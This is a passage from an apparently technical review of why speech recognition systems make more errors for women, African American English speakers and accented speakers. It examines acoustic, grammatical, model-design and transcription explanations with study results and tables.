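Postal districts were also a crude way to find the speakers. When the team trained a classifier to recognise the group by sound, it assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the group. Most of the extra speech may therefore have come from people who don't sound like the group, so the experiment probably understates how much the same number of hours from the right speakers would help. Giving the recogniser data on whether a user came from one of the 431 districts narrowed the gap further, to 38.5%, without any new recordings.

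## Tests of the acoustic explanation

Physical differences between voices could cause errors because the recogniser was trained on too few similar voices, which more recordings should fix. They could also leave the audio without information that distinguishes one word from another, and no amount of training speech can restore it.

### Pitch and the vocal tract

During a vowel, the vocal folds open and close at a rate called the fundamental frequency (f0), which listeners hear as pitch. It averages about 130 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in men and 220 Hz in women, mainly because men's vocal folds are about 60% longer. The vibration also produces harmonics, tones at every multiple of f0. The throat and mouth strengthen the harmonics near certain frequencies, called resonances or formants, and listeners identify the vowel from these frequencies.

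A high f0 makes the resonances harder to locate because it spaces the harmonics further apart. Between 300 and 3,400 Hz, roughly the range of a telephone line, a voice at 130 Hz has 24 harmonics and a voice at 220 Hz has 14. A resonance that falls between two harmonics shows up only as a boost to those harmonics. The higher voice also has less time between pulses from the vocal folds, 4.5 milliseconds instead of 7.7, so the vocal tract is still responding to one pulse when the next arrives.

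*Glottal Source Estimation Robustness* (Drugman, Dubuisson and colleagues, 2020) tested four methods of separating the vocal folds' signal from the vocal tract's, using synthetic vowels with pitches from 60 to 240 Hz. All four became less accurate as the pitch rose. However, a speech recogniser only has to identify the words, so it may not have the same problem.

The length of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, also matters. It is about 18 centimetres in men and 15 in women. A simple tube of length L, closed at one end, resonates at the frequencies

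F(k) = (2k − 1) × c / 4L

where k is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm, moist air. For 18 centimetres this gives roughly 490, 1,460, 2,430 and 3,400 Hz, and for 15 centimetres 580, 1,750, 2,920 and 4,080 Hz. All of the shorter tube's resonances are 20% higher. A recogniser trained mostly on men could therefore mistake a woman's vowel for a different one, but the vowel is no less distinct, and the recogniser could learn it from enough examples. In fact, women's vowels tend to be further apart from one another than men's. Phoneticians disagree about whether the reason is anatomy, clearer speech or a need to compensate for widely spaced harmonics.

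In Biometric Update's *Gender equality in speech recognition inherently challenging*, Delip Rao, co-founder of a speech technology start-up, gave a strong version of the acoustic explanation. He argued that physiology makes it hard to train a system to recognise women and men equally well, and that a common input format, which summarises the spectrum of each frame in a few numbers, makes the problem worse. If pitch had a large effect of its own, it should predict gender gaps across languages, but it explained little of them in Attanasio and colleagues' audit of 19 languages.

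### Telephone lines and codecs

The telephone provides the strongest case for lost information. According to Monson, who studies high-frequency sound in speech, mobile phones transmit only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, while some of the noise in consonants lies above 6,000 Hz. Vowels mostly survive, since the first three resonances of both tubes fall within the phone's range. But *Hello, who is this?*, a study of how telephone filters affect forensic speaker identification, notes that the energy of *s* peaks above the upper limit of most of these filters. Women's *s* usually peaks even higher because the cavity in front of the tongue is smaller. The phone line cuts off the peak of men's *s* too, so the sexes differ only in how much of the sound is lost.

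Two findings about children suggest that losing high frequencies can matter. Hearing Review's *Bandwidth Matters for Children Says New Study* reports that children may have trouble hearing *s* and *z* from female speakers when they cannot hear frequencies above 6,000–7,000 Hz. *A comparison of human and computer recognition accuracy for children's speech* (D'Arcy and Russell, 2005) cites earlier studies in which recognisers lost more accuracy on children's speech than on adults' when the bandwidth narrowed. This fits the acoustic explanation, because children have even shorter vocal tracts than women, but their speech also differs from adults' in other ways.

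Phone and internet calls also pass through a codec, software that compresses the audio for transmission. Lin and colleagues' statement that telephone codecs degrade women's voices more than men's is based on measurements in *On the Language and Gender Biases*. For that paper, Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) ran 6,300 clean recordings of 630 American speakers through codecs at 12 settings. A program called ViSQOL then compared each result with the original and estimated how good it would sound to a listener.

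Men's recordings scored higher than women's at every setting. The table shows nine of these settings and gives the size of the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts d into the chance that a random recording of a man scores higher than a random recording of a woman, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the averages were equal, that chance would be 50%.

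| Codec | Type | Kilobits per second | d | Chance that the man's recording scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 μ-law | Telephone | 64 | 1.24 | 81% |
| G.711 A-law | Telephone | 64 | 1.18 | 80% |
| G.729A | Telephone | 8 | 1.06 | 77% |
| Opus | Internet calls | 6 | 0.80 | 72% |
| Opus | Internet calls | 8 | 0.87 | 73% |
| Opus | Internet calls | 12 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Opus | Internet calls | 24 | 0.23 | 56% |
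| EnCodec | Neural network | 3 | 0.08 | 52% |
| EnCodec | Neural network | 24 | 0.37 | 60% |

The codecs with the widest gaps are also very common. G.711 carried more than 99% of the roughly 4.3 billion telephone calls recorded in the second half of 2024 by Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work.

Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that the telephone codecs' fixed rules suit the spectrum of men's voices, whereas neural codecs learned from data with enough women in it. A simpler explanation for G.711 is that it takes 8,000 samples per second and so cannot represent anything above 4,000 Hz. It only rounds each sample and does not model the voice. Opus can keep more of the high frequencies at higher bit rates, and its d at 24 kilobits per second is only about a quarter of its d at 8. The missing frequencies therefore probably matter more than the compression rules.

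Altwlkany and colleagues found almost no differences in quality between American dialect regions or races, so codecs are unlikely to explain much of the gap between varieties of US English. They didn't run a recogniser on the compressed audio, so it is unknown how many extra errors the loss of quality causes for women.

### Speaking style

In *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005) analysed 20 hours of prepared broadcasts and spontaneous telephone speech in French and American English. The word error rate was lower for women than for men in every condition, by between 0.7% and 7%. Recognisers should have done worse on women in the telephone calls if narrow bandwidth were a serious handicap. If the phone line did make women harder to recognise, some advantage in their speech must have more than made up for it.

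Adda-Decker and Lamel analysed the pronunciations that software had assigned to words in 4,000 hours of training speech. Women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations, while men's speech had a higher proportion of repetitions and filled pauses such as "um". Recognisers of that period relied on a pronunciation lexicon, so someone who shortened "probably" to "probly" would match it less well. Women's more standard pronunciation is therefore a plausible reason for their lower error rates, but the evidence is a correlation.

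VentureBeat's *Study finds that even the best speech recognition systems exhibit bias* describes a similar result for Dutch, where a recogniser trained on 1,185 women and 1,678 men did better on women in every speaking style. But women do not always have an advantage in spontaneous speech. In the French broadcasts Garnerin's team studied, women's median WER was 24 points higher than men's. How clearly people speak depends on their role and the situation, so the women and men in a test set may differ in speaking style for reasons that have little to do with gender.

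### Shifting pitch and resonances in the training data

Since women and men differ in both voice and speaking style, a good test would change the voices and leave everything else alone. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, did this to the training data. They trained an encoder-decoder recogniser from scratch on 504 hours of English TED talks, with men speaking in about 70% of the segments. During training, software altered some of the segments:

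1. It measured the pitch of the segment and drew a new median pitch at random, centred on 250 Hz for a woman's voice or 140 Hz for a man's. It then scaled the whole pitch curve to match.
2. To convert a voice to the other gender, it also multiplied the resonances by 1.2 to make a man sound like a woman, or by 0.8 for the reverse, without changing the duration.

The words, accent and hesitations stayed the same. The team tried two ways of choosing which segments to alter. In *Random*, the software altered half of all segments, giving each a female or male target with equal probability, which raised the share of female voices from about 30% to 40%. In *Opposite*, it converted 70% of men's segments and 30% of women's to the other gender. Fucci and colleagues describe the result as a perfect balance, but those probabilities would make about 70% of the voices female (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7).

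They tested the recognisers on two sets of TED talks, one of 27 talks and one of 12. For comparison, they trained another recogniser with a standard method that stretches or compresses the whole spectrum by a random amount, regardless of the speaker's gender. In the table, the gap is women's WER minus men's, in percentage points.

| Alteration of training data | 27 talks: women | Men | Gap | 12 talks: women | Men | Gap |
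|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 10.8% | −2.3 | 8.7% | 6.6% | 2.1 |
| Whole spectrum | 8.6% | 11.0% | −2.4 | 9.0% | 7.6% | 1.4 |
| *Random* | 7.7% | 10.5% | −2.8 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 1.5 |
| *Opposite* | 7.7% | 10.6% | −2.9 | 8.4% | 7.0% | 1.4 |

*Random* cut women's errors by 9.9% on the first set (27 talks) and 7.1% on the second (12 talks), with little or no change for men. On both sets the gap moved about 0.6 points in women's favour. This widened it on the first set, where women had started ahead, and narrowed it by about 30% on the second, where they had started behind. The gap differed far more between the two sets, by 4.4 points, even though the recogniser was the same. Fucci and colleagues suspect that the speakers' accents explain this difference, since ten of the 12 speakers in the second set were American but only a third of those in the first were.

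They then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When the software shifted pitch but not resonances, women's gains fell to 6.2% on the first set and 4.5% on the second. When it also kept every voice within its own gender's pitch range, women gained only 0.6% on the first set and still 4.5% on the second, while men did worse than with no alteration. Most of the benefit on the first set, the larger of the two, therefore came from voices that crossed into the other gender's range.

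The improvement also varied with pitch. Errors fell by around 10% or more for men at 100–110, 180 and 220 Hz, and for women at 200–230 and 270–280 Hz. These pitches are mostly at the edges of each gender's range, and gains were smaller near the middle, where most speakers are. If high pitch were a problem in itself, the gains from extra variety should not have peaked among men with low voices as well as those with unusually high ones.

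This result connects the acoustic and training-data explanations. A recogniser has many similar training examples for a common type of voice, but for a rare one it has to generalise from voices with different harmonics and resonances. Acoustic differences therefore cause the most trouble where examples are scarce. A man at 210 Hz can be as poorly represented as a woman at 280 Hz, and counting hours of training speech by gender would miss both.

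The pitch analysis is only suggestive. Fucci and colleagues counted words at each pitch in the test talks, not in the training data, and assumed that the same pitches were rare in both. Some pitch ranges had few words, and errors rose slightly at 90 and 170 Hz for men and at 290 Hz for women. The conversion also only imitates women's speech, so real recordings might have helped more.

### Rhythm and pronunciation

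For accents, the acoustic explanation is more about the timing and pronunciation of words than vocal tract size. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested whether rhythm explains errors on African American English (AAE). Twenty Black teenagers who spoke AAE and 19 white adults read the same paragraph, and the commercial recogniser Deepgram transcribed the recordings. The word error rate was 8.4 points higher for the AAE speakers.

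The researchers calculated seven measures of rhythm for each phrase, of which the variability of vowel length mattered most. This is the standard deviation of the vowels' durations, adjusted for speaking rate. Speakers who alternate long and short vowels score higher than those whose vowels all last about the same time. Phrases with more variable vowel length had more errors in AAE but fewer in the white speakers' English.

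But the AAE speakers' vowels were less variable on average than the white speakers'. According to the relationship Lai and Holliday found, the recogniser would have made more errors on the AAE speakers if their vowels had been as variable as the white speakers', and the gap would have been wider. Rhythm may therefore help explain which AAE phrases a recogniser gets wrong, but not why it did worse on the AAE speakers overall.

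The relationship is also weaker than it looks. Lai and Holliday give an R² of 0.45, meaning that their model explained 45% of the variation in WER. But the test statistic they report, F = 16.2 with 3 and 488 degrees of freedom, implies

R² = (3 × 16.2) / (3 × 16.2 + 488) = 0.09

and this 9% includes the difference between the two groups. The model treated 492 phrases as independent, although they came from only 39 people. The groups also differed in age and recording conditions, since the white speakers used an online recording service and the teenagers recorded at school. The 8.4-point gap may therefore not be due entirely to dialect.

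In *Rhythm and the role of rhythmic variation in speech recognition* (2024), a follow-up on AAE speakers, Lai and Holliday again found more errors in phrases with more variable vowels, and in phrases where vowels took up a smaller share of the time. They suggest that the causes include shortened unstressed vowels, the shortening of repeated words, and the single long vowel that many AAE speakers use in words like "time". Adda-Decker and Lamel also attributed men's higher error rates partly to reduced speech.

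Speaking rate is another possible cause of the gap. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* reports that Google's recogniser made more errors on faster speech, but it still did better on non-marginalised varieties than on marginalised ones when speaking rates were similar. Slowing down did not consistently help speakers with many features of a marginalised accent. If speed were the main cause, most of the gap should have disappeared at similar speaking rates.

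The other candidate is pronunciations that a recogniser has rarely or never heard. O'Neill and Carson-Berndsen linked such pronunciations to repeated errors among people with the same first language. For American varieties, Scott and colleagues looked for a similar link in their recordings from Washington State. They annotated 11 features of pronunciation and counted how often three of them coincided with errors:

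- **"Cot" and "caught".** Some speakers use different vowels in these words, while others pronounce them alike.
- **"Pin" and "pen".** Some speakers merge the two vowels before *n* or *m*.
- **Consonant clusters.** A speaker may drop the last sound of a cluster, as in "tes" for "test".

Scott and colleagues' counts do not support their conclusion that vowel differences drive the errors and that training data contain too little speech with these pronunciations. Over the four commercial recognisers, the three features with published counts coincided with 36 of 6,305 errors for the African American speakers and 26 of 4,951 for the white speakers. They therefore account for 10 of the 1,354 extra errors, or less than 1%. The white speakers also pronounced "cot" and "caught" differently almost as often as the African American speakers did. The eight features without published counts could explain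 more. However, the researchers inferred what was in the training data from the errors and did not inspect it.

Consonant clusters may matter more in other recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Wassink and colleagues, also in the Pacific Northwest, in which cluster reduction was the most common feature behind AAE-related errors.

### Effects that would survive equal representation

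Women's higher resonances should cause little trouble once a recogniser has been trained on enough women's speech. Their more widely spaced harmonics could still reduce accuracy, but any effect is probably small in read speech recorded with a good microphone, since the gap left after balanced training favoured men on the "clean" part of LibriSpeech and women on the harder part.

Equal representation in the training data would not remove the effect of losing high frequencies on the telephone, because the recogniser never receives them. This loss has the largest measured effect on sound quality, but its effect on WER is unknown. A direct test would train a recogniser on equal amounts of telephone speech from women and men, then pass the same recordings of both through a telephone codec and compare the increase in errors. Differences in how clearly women and men speak would also remain, but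 they favour women in Adda-Decker and Lamel's data. If both effects are present in phone calls, they could partly cancel out.

A recogniser could learn most features of an accent, because they do not remove information. Mergers are an exception, since if someone pronounces "pin" and "pen" identically, even a recogniser trained on thousands of similar speakers has to choose between them from context. The same applies when a dropped consonant turns one word into another, as when "cold" becomes "coal". In ordinary sentences, context usually shows which word was meant. Even in Scott's word lists, where context gave almost no help, the "pin" merger and reduced consonant clusters together coincided with only 18 of the 6,305 errors for African American speakers.

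## Tests of grammar, vocabulary and model design

Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases, so they could learn little about the effect of grammar. To isolate that effect, other researchers compare sentences with and without one dialect feature, all from speakers of that dialect.

### Verbs in African American English

In AAE, "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. Linguists call this habitual "be". It sounds like the "be" in "he wanted to be a lawyer", so if a recogniser gets it wrong more often, the cause is more likely to be the surrounding words than the sound. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) compared 376 habitual uses of "be" with 2,974 non-habitual ones from CORAAL, the interviews that Koenecke's team also used. Google's recogniser got 72% of the non-habitual uses right and 33%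 of the habitual ones, while Mozilla's DeepSpeech got 39% and 8%. Both systems also made more errors on the words around habitual "be". Google's WER on the words before "be" was 37% in non-habitual utterances and 55% in habitual ones.

Martin and Tang blame language models that have learned little AAE. Such a model gives "I be in my office" a low probability, so the recogniser may write "I'll be in my office" instead. One wrong word can lead to another, as when "melting ice" becomes "cooking rice". However, they did not examine either system's language model, and the evidence on neighbouring words is mixed. With DeepSpeech, once they controlled for whether "be" was right, only the words after a habitual "be" still had extra errors, as expected if the language model works from left to right. With Google, the extra errors came mainly before it. Sentences with habitual "be" probably contain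 other features of AAE too, which could cause errors on either side.

Speakers of AAE can also leave out "is" and "are", as in "she happy" or "they walking too fast". In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Hamid Mojarad and Kevin Tang measured how this affects speech recognition on 10,036 CORAAL utterances from 223 speakers, and compared it with the effect of reduced consonant clusters, such as "tes" for "test". Two of the five recognisers they used come from the Kaldi toolkit and have the classical design with a separate language model.

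| Recogniser | Hours of training speech | Overall WER | Extra WER when "is" or "are" is missing (points) | Odds ratio, full against reduced cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, small training set | 250 | 56.4% | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| Kaldi, large training set | 2,500 | 55.3% | 13.6 | 2.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 960 | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 960 | 42.1% | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| Whisper tiny | hundreds of thousands | 28.5% | 11.7 | 1.2 |

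The last column shows how much higher the odds of an exact transcription were when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster. Dropping a consonant made that word harder for every system to transcribe. But it raised the WER of the utterance by about 3 points at most, and the effect remained only for wav2vec 2.0 large when the analysis counted each utterance once. When an utterance had both features, their effects were additive.

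The effect of a missing verb is large, but it may not mean that the recogniser got the whole utterance wrong. In an eight-word utterance, one error adds 12.5 percentage points to the WER, so a recogniser that inserted the missing "is" could produce an effect of this size. Leaving out a verb also shortens the reference transcript, which raises the WER for the same number of errors. Two errors give a WER of 25% in eight words and 29% in seven. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing. Words with final clusters elsewhere in the same utterance were also less likely to be recognised correctly, which suggests wider errors, but those utterances may have been harder for other reasons.

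The small effect of dropped consonants is also uncertain. Software decided which consonant clusters were reduced, and it agreed with one human annotator on 64% of the words and with another on 41%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 60%. Mislabelling makes the reduced and unreduced words look more alike, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

Ten times as much training speech hardly improved the Kaldi system and did not reduce the effect of a missing verb. That speech came from audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube, and may have included very little AAE. The text used to train language models also contains little AAE. Mojarad and Tang cite a count by Deas and colleagues (2025) in which AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open text collections, and common quality filters removed it more often than mainstream English. If recognisers mishandle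 AAE verbs because of this shortage of text, the training data is indirectly causing the errors, but counting hours of speech would not reveal this.

More AAE text should then help without any new recordings. In an earlier study, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang ran wav2vec 2.0 on interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC, first alone and then with a language model trained on transcripts of interviews in the city. With the language model, errors on words ending in a cluster or in "-ing" fell by 35%, from 12,734 to 8,283. But the transcripts included the test interviews themselves, so the gain on new speech would probably be smaller. Even with this advantage, reduced pronunciations such as "tes" raised the WER by about 3 points. The study included no white speakers, so it did not test whether the language model would narrow the gap between groups.

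### Errors in Bradford and Leicester

Grammar seems to matter less in a study of English accents. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, classified every error that a version of Whisper made on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men. Five were from Bradford, in West Yorkshire, and eight from Leicester, in the East Midlands. The model got about 10% of the content wrong, and 59% of its 1,341 errors were substitutions. Of the substitutions, 69% sounded at least partly like what the speaker had said.

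Many of the other substitutions affected non-standard grammar, hesitations or words next to another error. The recogniser changed "I were like just messing about" to "I don't like just messing about" and "they was" to "they were". It also inserted small words that made a sentence more standard. Harrington and colleagues do not count the errors that grammar caused, but sound-alike errors clearly outnumber them. An earlier study by Harrington, which did include speakers of standard southern English, also found that many of the substitutions for West Yorkshire speakers came from their pronunciation.

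Vocabulary caused some of the most obvious mistakes. The recogniser got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. It turned "Bradford" into "Brazil" in one sentence, and "Gurmukhi", the script that Sikhs use for Punjabi, into "good monkey". Such names are presumably rare in Whisper's training data, so the errors would again be an indirect effect of the data. But the recogniser might make the same mistakes with speakers who have a standard accent, and the 2026 study had none for comparison.

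### Nine recognisers in three designs

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether LLM decoders, which are trained mostly on standard written English, make gaps worse. They compared nine recognisers: wav2vec 2.0, which has no decoder; three sizes of Whisper; and five systems with LLM decoders from Alibaba (Qwen3-ASR), NVIDIA (Canary-Qwen) and IBM (Granite-Speech). They measured ethnicity gaps on about 26,500 recordings from Fair-Speech and accent gaps on about 16,400 from Common Voice.

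Both ratios in the table are the highest group WER divided by the lowest. Both gaps are in percentage points. The compression column shows how much each LLM-based system compresses the audio before it reaches the decoder.

| Recogniser | Compression | Black–white gap | Ethnicity ratio | Indian–US gap | Accent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | – | 15.3 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Whisper small | – | 8.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
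| Whisper medium | – | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | – | 0.8 | 3.1 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Low | 8.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 6.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | High | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | High | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with all nine recognisers. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that LLM decoders do not widen racial gaps, because the ethnicity ratio is between 2.3 and 3.7 for those systems and between 3.1 and 4.0 for Whisper. But this ratio compares Black speakers with the best-served group, which varies between systems. For Whisper that group is Asian speakers, and white speakers have nearly three times their WER with large-v3. The gap between Black and white speakers is wider with all five LLM-based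 systems than with Whisper medium and large-v3, both in percentage points and as a ratio. A safer conclusion is that LLM decoders have not made recognition clearly worse for Black speakers, whose WER was 8–13% with these systems and 10–19% with Whisper.

wav2vec 2.0, the recogniser without a decoder, had the widest Black–white gap in percentage points, which is evidence against decoders causing most of the gap. But it also had much less training speech than the others, all of it from audiobooks. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of model design and training data. They also treat the gaps on Fair-Speech as purely acoustic, saying that everyone read the same sentences. But Veliche and colleagues report that the speakers worded their own commands, so grammar and vocabulary may have contributed.

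Whisper small and medium offer a cleaner comparison, since OpenAI trained both on the same data. The medium model has about three times as many weights, and its Black–white gap is less than a third as wide. Roll and Graham also found that the gap in points for second-language speakers was narrower in larger Whisper models. The training data may still contribute, if the small model's limited capacity went mostly to common kinds of speech.

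On Common Voice, the nine recognisers' WER for women was equal to their WER for men or up to 12% higher, but on Fair-Speech the same recognisers' WER for men was 1.3 to 2.4 times their WER for women. A decoder that favoured one gender should have done so on both collections.

### Invented words

On the 511 Indian-accented recordings in Common Voice, Whisper's WER went from 17.6% to 13.2% to 19.0% as the model grew. Substitutions fell from 12.9% to 10.0% to 8.3%, but the largest model inserted 495 words that nobody had said, equal to 9.6% of the words in the reference transcripts. In one recording "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens", and in another the output repeated "the 1st day of" many times. Without insertions, the three error rates would have been 14.4%, 11.7% and 9.4%.

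A few recordings may account for most of the insertions. The 95% interval around the 19.0% error rate runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, and its lower end is almost exactly the error rate without insertions. One or two transcripts with many inserted words would produce such an interval, because some of the random resamples used to calculate it would miss those recordings and others would include them several times. In the AppTek call-centre audit, by contrast, large-v3 made about a third as many errors on Indian speakers as large-v2.

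Ginjala and colleagues also had every recogniser choose the most likely next word fragment at each step, whereas OpenAI's own procedure for Whisper tries again when the output becomes too repetitive. Runaway text is therefore mainly a decoding fault, which developers can reduce without collecting more recordings. It may still start more often on unfamiliar speech. Large-v3's insertion rate was 9.6% for Indian accents and 1.0% for American ones.

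Tests with damaged audio suggest that which group the damage affects depends partly on chance. When the researchers added silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, large-v3's WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% on Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% on the accents of England. When they blanked out 30% of the audio in Fair-Speech, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repeated loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which has an LLM decoder, inserted only 1,353, so LLM decoders do not necessarily insert more text than ordinary ones.

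Background noise had a more consistent effect. With moderate noise, the word error rate of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents, so tests on clean recordings can understate an accent gap.

### Audio compression

Ginjala and colleagues argue that audio compression predicts accent gaps better than LLM size does. Among the three systems with roughly two billion weights, the accent ratio is 1.8 with low compression, 2.0 with medium compression and 3.3 with high compression. Compression is a plausible explanation because it could discard the fine detail that distinguishes one accent's vowels from another's.

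The evidence that audio compression widens accent gaps is thin. Qwen3-ASR-0.6B compresses the audio no more than the larger Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but its ratio of 2.7 is worse than that of Canary-Qwen, which compresses more. Granite-Speech-2B's high ratio depends on its very low WER, 3.1%, on just 99 Canadian recordings. Its gap between Indian and American accents is 2.0 points, the same as for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The three systems also come from three companies with different training data, so any of the differences between them could be due to the data.

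Varying compression within one system would be a better test. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy did this in their study of random seeds and found that compression explained most of the variation in the gender gap. Their result makes an effect on accent gaps more plausible, but the nine-model comparison cannot establish one.

### Where in the network gaps appear

Some models transcribe speech into phonetic symbols instead of words, so they can't rely on vocabulary or grammar. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports little sign of a systematic gender gap in two such models. Among the American accent groups in one test, both models had their highest error rates on the "Latino" and "Asian" groups. Accent gaps can therefore arise before a recogniser chooses any words.

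Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, looked for the layer where gaps between groups of speakers begin. They took seven networks pre-trained on untranscribed speech, plus the encoder of Whisper medium, and trained a recogniser with a single linear layer on the output of each layer. Non-native speakers and children had above-average error rates from the first layers onwards, while the difference between women and men was negligible at every layer. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered errors but hardly changed the differences between groups, even when they added a method meant to remove speaker information from the later layers.

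They conclude that pre-training establishes the bias, but one of their results complicates this. A network pre-trained only on French had the same pattern of errors on English as the others. A shortage of non-native English in pre-training cannot explain its gap between native and non-native speakers, because its pre-training included no English. The gap must come from the English recordings used to train the linear layers or from the speech itself, for instance if non-native speakers differ more from one another.

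The gaps also grew from layer to layer as overall accuracy improved. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* describes a similar pattern in Whisper and two NVIDIA models. Speakers cluster by first language within the first few layers, and these clusters are more strongly linked to errors in deeper layers. Minimal recognisers trained on the earliest layers get almost everything wrong for everyone, which leaves little room for a gap, so the growth does not show that later layers add bias.

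### Erasing accent and gender

If a network treats speakers differently because it detects their gender or accent, removing that information should narrow the gap. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow erased gender from every layer of two recognisers, so that a simple classifier could no longer tell women from men in the output of the final layers. On LibriSpeech, WER went from 2.76% to 2.77% for wav2vec 2.0 and from 2.1% to 2.9% for HuBERT, a similar network. Recognition hardly depends on the erased information, at least in wav2vec 2.0. They did not report separate error rates for women and men, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

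Reducing the accent information inside a speech recognition model may make recognition worse. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) found the eight directions in wav2vec 2.0's third layer that best separated seven accents of English, and halved each recording's component along them. Average WER rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served accents widened from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Parekh suggests that the same directions also distinguish speech sounds, so weakening them makes words harder to recognise. This is plausible, but the study used one model and 100 recordings per accent, so a change of 0.4 points could easily be chance.

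Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried shifting the information instead of removing it. They averaged a network's internal states for a group with few errors and for a group with more, then added the difference to the states at every moment of the second group's recordings. For example, they shifted the states for Spanish speakers towards those for native English speakers. In the 22 settings they selected for a final test, the largest improvement was 0.7 points, on a gap of 8.7. In one case, a classifier at the next layer labelled 99.9% of men's recordings as female after the shift, up from 8.1%, but WER rose slightly.

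These failures provide little evidence for or against the training-data explanation. An accent changes different vowels in different ways, so adding the same numbers to every moment of a recording could not correct them all. Retraining on accented speech adjusts weights throughout the network, which can then learn a separate correction for each sound.

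## The effect of transcription and scoring conventions

Transcribers affect measured accuracy in two ways. A recogniser learns their habits from its training transcripts, and its errors are counted against their reference transcripts. For both, transcribers must choose how to write speech that does not match standard written English. Those choices can change a group's error rate even when the recogniser has identified every word correctly.

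### Verbatim and edited transcripts

A verbatim transcript keeps everything the speaker said, including "um", false starts and repeated words. An edited transcript leaves these out and may change the wording slightly for readability. Transcription companies sell both. Neither term specifies how to transcribe dialect grammar or reduced forms such as "gonna".

If someone says "he don't know what he gonna do" and the recogniser writes "he doesn't know what he's going to do", the word error rate (WER) depends on which version the reference transcript uses.

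| Reference transcript | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| he don't know what he gonna do | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| he don't know what he going to do | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| he doesn't know what he's going to do | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Against the verbatim reference, the recogniser made three substitutions ("doesn't", "he's" and "going") and one insertion ("to"). Expanding "gonna" to "going to" removes two of these four errors. Using the tidied reference removes the other two, but a recogniser that wrote exactly what the speaker said would then have a WER of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues argue that scoring by WER requires one correct text, often in the standard spelling of a prestige variety, and so can enforce conformity.

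Expanding "gonna" to "going to" is an example of text normalisation, in which researchers apply the same rules to the reference and the output before counting errors. Koenecke and colleagues went further than most in their audit of five commercial systems. They changed "tryna" to "trying to" and "aks" to "ask", and deleted swear words and fillers such as "um", because the systems treated these differently. They measured the 16-point gap between Black and white speakers after making these changes. Such rules work well for spelling but not for grammar. A rule that ignored an inserted "is" would have to identify where the speaker had left the word out, and the recogniser's change to the speaker's words would then no longer count as an error.

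### Six transcripts of the same interviews

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much transcripts of AAE vary. They took 27 recordings, about ten hours in all, from the CORAAL interviews and compared six transcripts of them. People made four:

- CORAAL's own transcript, by researchers familiar with AAE who had the whole recording and corrected the text in several rounds;
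- a verbatim transcript from the transcription company Rev;
- a second one from Rev, ordered with the accent marked as African American in the hope of getting transcribers who knew the variety better;
- a verbatim transcript from another company, Amberscript.

The two automatic transcripts came from Rev's own recogniser, which aims at verbatim text, and from Whisper large-v2.

When the team scored one human transcript against another as if it were a recogniser's output, the WER ranged from about 10% to about 20%. The two Rev transcripts were closest. CORAAL's and Amberscript's were furthest apart, mainly because of insertions. Disagreement between professional transcribers is therefore as large as the 10.1% average WER for African American speakers in the AppTek call-centre audit. Using a different transcript as the reference changed both recognisers' WER by about 5%, apparently in percentage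 points, and both had their highest WER against Amberscript's transcript.

Heuser and colleagues then wrote automatic tests for three kinds of difference.

| Kind of difference | What the tests looked for | Share of all differences |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim style | Missing or altered fillers, restarts and repeated words | Largest |
| Grammar | 17 tests based on features of AAE | Second |
| Reductions | "gonna" or "going to", "she'll" or "she will" | Very small |

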